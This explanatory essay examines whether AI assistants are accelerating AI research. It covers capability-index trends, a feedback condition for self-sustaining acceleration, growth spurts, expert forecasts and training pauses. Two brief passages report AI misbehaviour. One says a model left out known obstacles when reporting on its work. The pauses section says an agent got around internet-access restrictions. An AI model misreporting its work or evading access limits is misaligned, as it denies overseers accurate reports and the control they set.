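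Progress can also hold steady while AI assistants speed up research. Suppose discoveries have become harder, and laboratories without AI would now manage only 10 points a year. If assistants bring the pace back to 14, research is 1.4 times as fast as it would be without them, but the index rises no faster than before. The index can show whether progress has accelerated, but measuring the research speed-up also requires knowing how fast progress would have been without the assistants.

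### No sustained doubling

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reports no sustained twofold acceleration in progress due to AI. One unusually good model wouldn't meet that standard, and neither would a faster pace that came from more chips or a new training method. The finding is consistent with a research speed-up of 1.5, for example, which is well above the 1.1 at which the interval might begin.

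Outsiders can't easily check such a judgement against Epoch's scores. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes that covers Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview, Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its data overlaps little with the public data, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

A doubling in the pace of progress would show up fairly quickly on Epoch's scale. Claude Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 points. If the pace rose from 14 to 28 points a year, the leading model would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. Speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 would add only 1.4 points a year, which could go unnoticed for two years or more. A trend through many models is somewhat more precise than any one score, however, so it could reveal the change sooner.

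### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Even if AI has not yet changed the pace much, the feedback could be close to the level at which acceleration sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as a product of three factors:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a laboratory needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The returns to research are the *r* in the earlier feedback equations, and *r* is the only factor that matters under full automation. While people still do part of the work, the other two factors determine how much additional research a gain in efficiency produces.

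| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | Growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort | about 1 |
| Response of effort to ability | Proportional rise in research effort for each index point | unknown |
| Response of ability to efficiency | Index points for each unit of growth in efficiency, on a logarithmic scale | about 6.5 |

The first value is the ratio of two growth rates. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the computing power for experiments, so the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The 6.5 is the slope of the index against training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more computing power raise ability in the same way.

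If a laboratory makes its algorithms 1% more efficient, its next model scores 0.065 index points higher. With returns of 1, research must become 1% more productive to produce another 1% of efficiency, so those 0.065 points must supply that 1%. The missing value is therefore 1/6.5, or a gain in research productivity of about 15% per index point.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with two versions of Claude. Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if changing to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. But the difference is 1.8 points in Epoch's September table, which would raise the required gain to nearly 30%. Each score is also uncertain by about two points, so comparing one pair of models isn't enough to answer the question.

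The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. In the next table, research effort triples every year and only the growth in efficiency varies. Most of the rates are estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The sixfold rate is from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns to research | Required gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
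| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would lower the returns and raise the requirement. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Another problem with the 6.5 figure is that, according to some research, many algorithmic improvements work best, or only, in very large training runs. The condition is about what would happen if computing power stopped growing, and such improvements would then soon stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues add that laboratories may have found this kind of algorithm because their computing power was growing. With a fixed supply of chips, laboratories might look for methods that suit smaller runs.

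### From a fourfold gain to 9%

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the unknown factor from Anthropic's staff poll. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point multiplied it by the sixteenth root of four, or about 1.09.

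The resulting 9% is below the 15% requirement and is more likely to be too high than too low. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and it refers to Mythos Preview, while the 16 index points lead up to a different model. Most importantly, the gain is in labour alone. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's weight in research is also a third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 2.9% per index point.

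The steady trend in the index fits the lower of these two figures better. The leading models gain about 14 points a year. At 9% per point, AI would have been multiplying research effort by 3.3 every year, on top of the tripling from staff and chips. With returns of 1, this would eventually add about 8 points a year to the index. At 2.9% per point, the added gain would be 2 to 3 points a year. An extra 8 points a year should be visible by now unless the effect takes a long time to arrive, but an extra 2 or 3 could easily be hidden by noise.

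Naam argues that the loop would have to be several times as strong for progress to run away. The lower figure gives a similar result, since 15% is about five times 2.9%. Under the more generous estimate, the loop would have to be only 1.7 times as strong.

But both figures are averages since early 2025, and the latest models may contribute much more than the early ones did. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scores about halfway between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 on the index. If it made staff 1.3 times as productive and later models raised that to four times, each index point after Opus 4.5 increased productivity by 15%. On the generous reading of the poll, Anthropic could therefore already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

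Newer evidence also suggests that assistants are contributing more. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It was the first model at that level released outside the company. The rating concerns what the model can do, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI's research has sped up. In the same assessment, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found the model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and researchers who can't trust such reports have to spend time checking them.

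The index also doesn't measure falling costs. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims that the new Astra beats the previous one on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If research tasks became cheaper by the same factor, a laboratory could run three times as many assistants on the same budget. Cunningham and colleagues model falling costs as a separate feedback loop, which could push total feedback over the threshold when the main loop alone would not reach it.

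They think this second loop is currently weak. In a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. Agents found their first improvements for much less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agents seem to find the easy improvements quickly and then have trouble with the harder ones.

Money creates other feedback loops, because better models earn more revenue, which buys chips and data for the next models. The version of the condition that includes these loops adds their strengths to that of the software loop. Under the 9% estimate, the software loop has a strength of 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1. The economic loops are slower, because a laboratory has to sell its products, raise money and wait for chips.

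Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They don't consider the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forethought concludes that even above the threshold, infinite growth at a fixed date is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, though progress can be faster than exponential without it.

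### Growth spurts

During one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, feedback can exceed one for a while and then fall back.

Suppose a training run has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Doubling that part's efficiency makes the whole run 33% more efficient. The next doubling adds 20%, and the one after that 11%. The improved part starts as half of the cost and shrinks to a third, a fifth and then a ninth, so each further doubling helps less. A feedback loop that started with a strength of 1.5 would weaken to 1.0 after the first doubling and 0.6 after the second, even if AI stayed just as good at finding improvements.

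A laboratory's research could run several times faster for some months, then slow down until AI learned to help with the part of the work it had not been helping with. During such a spurt, the laboratory might reasonably think that takeoff had begun. If there were several spurts between weaker research assistants and automated research, the interval would be longer than anyone would predict from the first spurt. It would also be hard to date, because the speed-up could pass a threshold such as twofold more than once.

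### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues' feedback condition includes only the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms, not the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could therefore make itself more efficient at a self-sustaining, accelerating pace while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm improved no faster than before.

Whether broad ability also accelerates depends on how well efficiency gains carry over to it. Suppose the feedback loop for narrow ability has a strength of 1.2, so progress in algorithms is speeding up. If each 1% gain in efficiency also makes the next one 0.3% less useful for broad ability, the combined strength is 0.9, and growth in broad ability slows. This could happen if algorithms kept improving but broad work required data that laboratories didn't have.

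Epoch's results suggest that this difference already exists to some extent. The three measures that sped up depend mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and laboratories can train models on the result. In November 2026 Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

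If the acceleration is narrow, Yudkowsky could be right about visible effects even if Christiano is right about the order. Weaker assistants would come first and speed up research for years, but people outside the laboratories would mainly notice better software and solved mathematics problems. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They also describe how it could spread, for example if a system optimising benchmarks found a way for models to learn from very few examples.

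### How much friction to expect

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks losses will keep the feedback loop from running away. He argues that AI can already lower a single error score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. He estimates that in the last stages of training a leading model, the final 1–3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job.

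His second argument is that adding more agents helps less and less. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, people decide which projects get computing power, and he doubts that they would give billions of dollars' worth to agents working alone.

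These are good reasons to expect research effort to respond weakly to AI ability today, but they are less convincing as permanent limits. AI may learn to direct hundreds of agents, and Lambert expects only that AI will meet the same problem "soon enough". A company could also give agents more computing power as soon as they used it better than people did. His point that agents may refine existing methods without finding the next one is his strongest, because the move to reasoning models shows how much a new method can matter.

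Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. The index has risen in nearly a straight line since late 2024, but each added point corresponds to multiplying effective compute, so the same progress looks exponential when plotted as effective compute. Yudkowsky's old question about what to put on the vertical axis still applies.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds nearly the opposite view, that AI is already speeding up progress drastically. He can see internal results that Lambert can't. But his company's assessment in September did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, so any speed-up from AI in Anthropic's research overall is probably either less than twofold or very recent.

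Forecasts differ as widely. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its successor without people. These forecasts don't directly conflict, because a system could be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

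### Pauses

The pace also depends on companies' decisions to pause. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In September, when an agent got around restrictions on internet access, the company announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It was releasing new models again by 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Local opposition can also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that it ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If laboratories or governments hold back whenever assistants become hard to control, the length of the interval between weak assistants and automated research will depend partly on their decisions. But a pause could shorten the later part of that interval if researchers kept finding improvements during it and applied them all at once when training resumed.

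Pauses also make the trend harder to interpret. At 14 points a year, two weeks without progress reduce the year's gain by about half a point, far less than the margin of error on one model's score. A longer pause could hide a real research speed-up. If assistants made progress 20% faster but laboratories paused for two months of the year, the index would still rise by 14 points (14 × 1.2 × 10/12).
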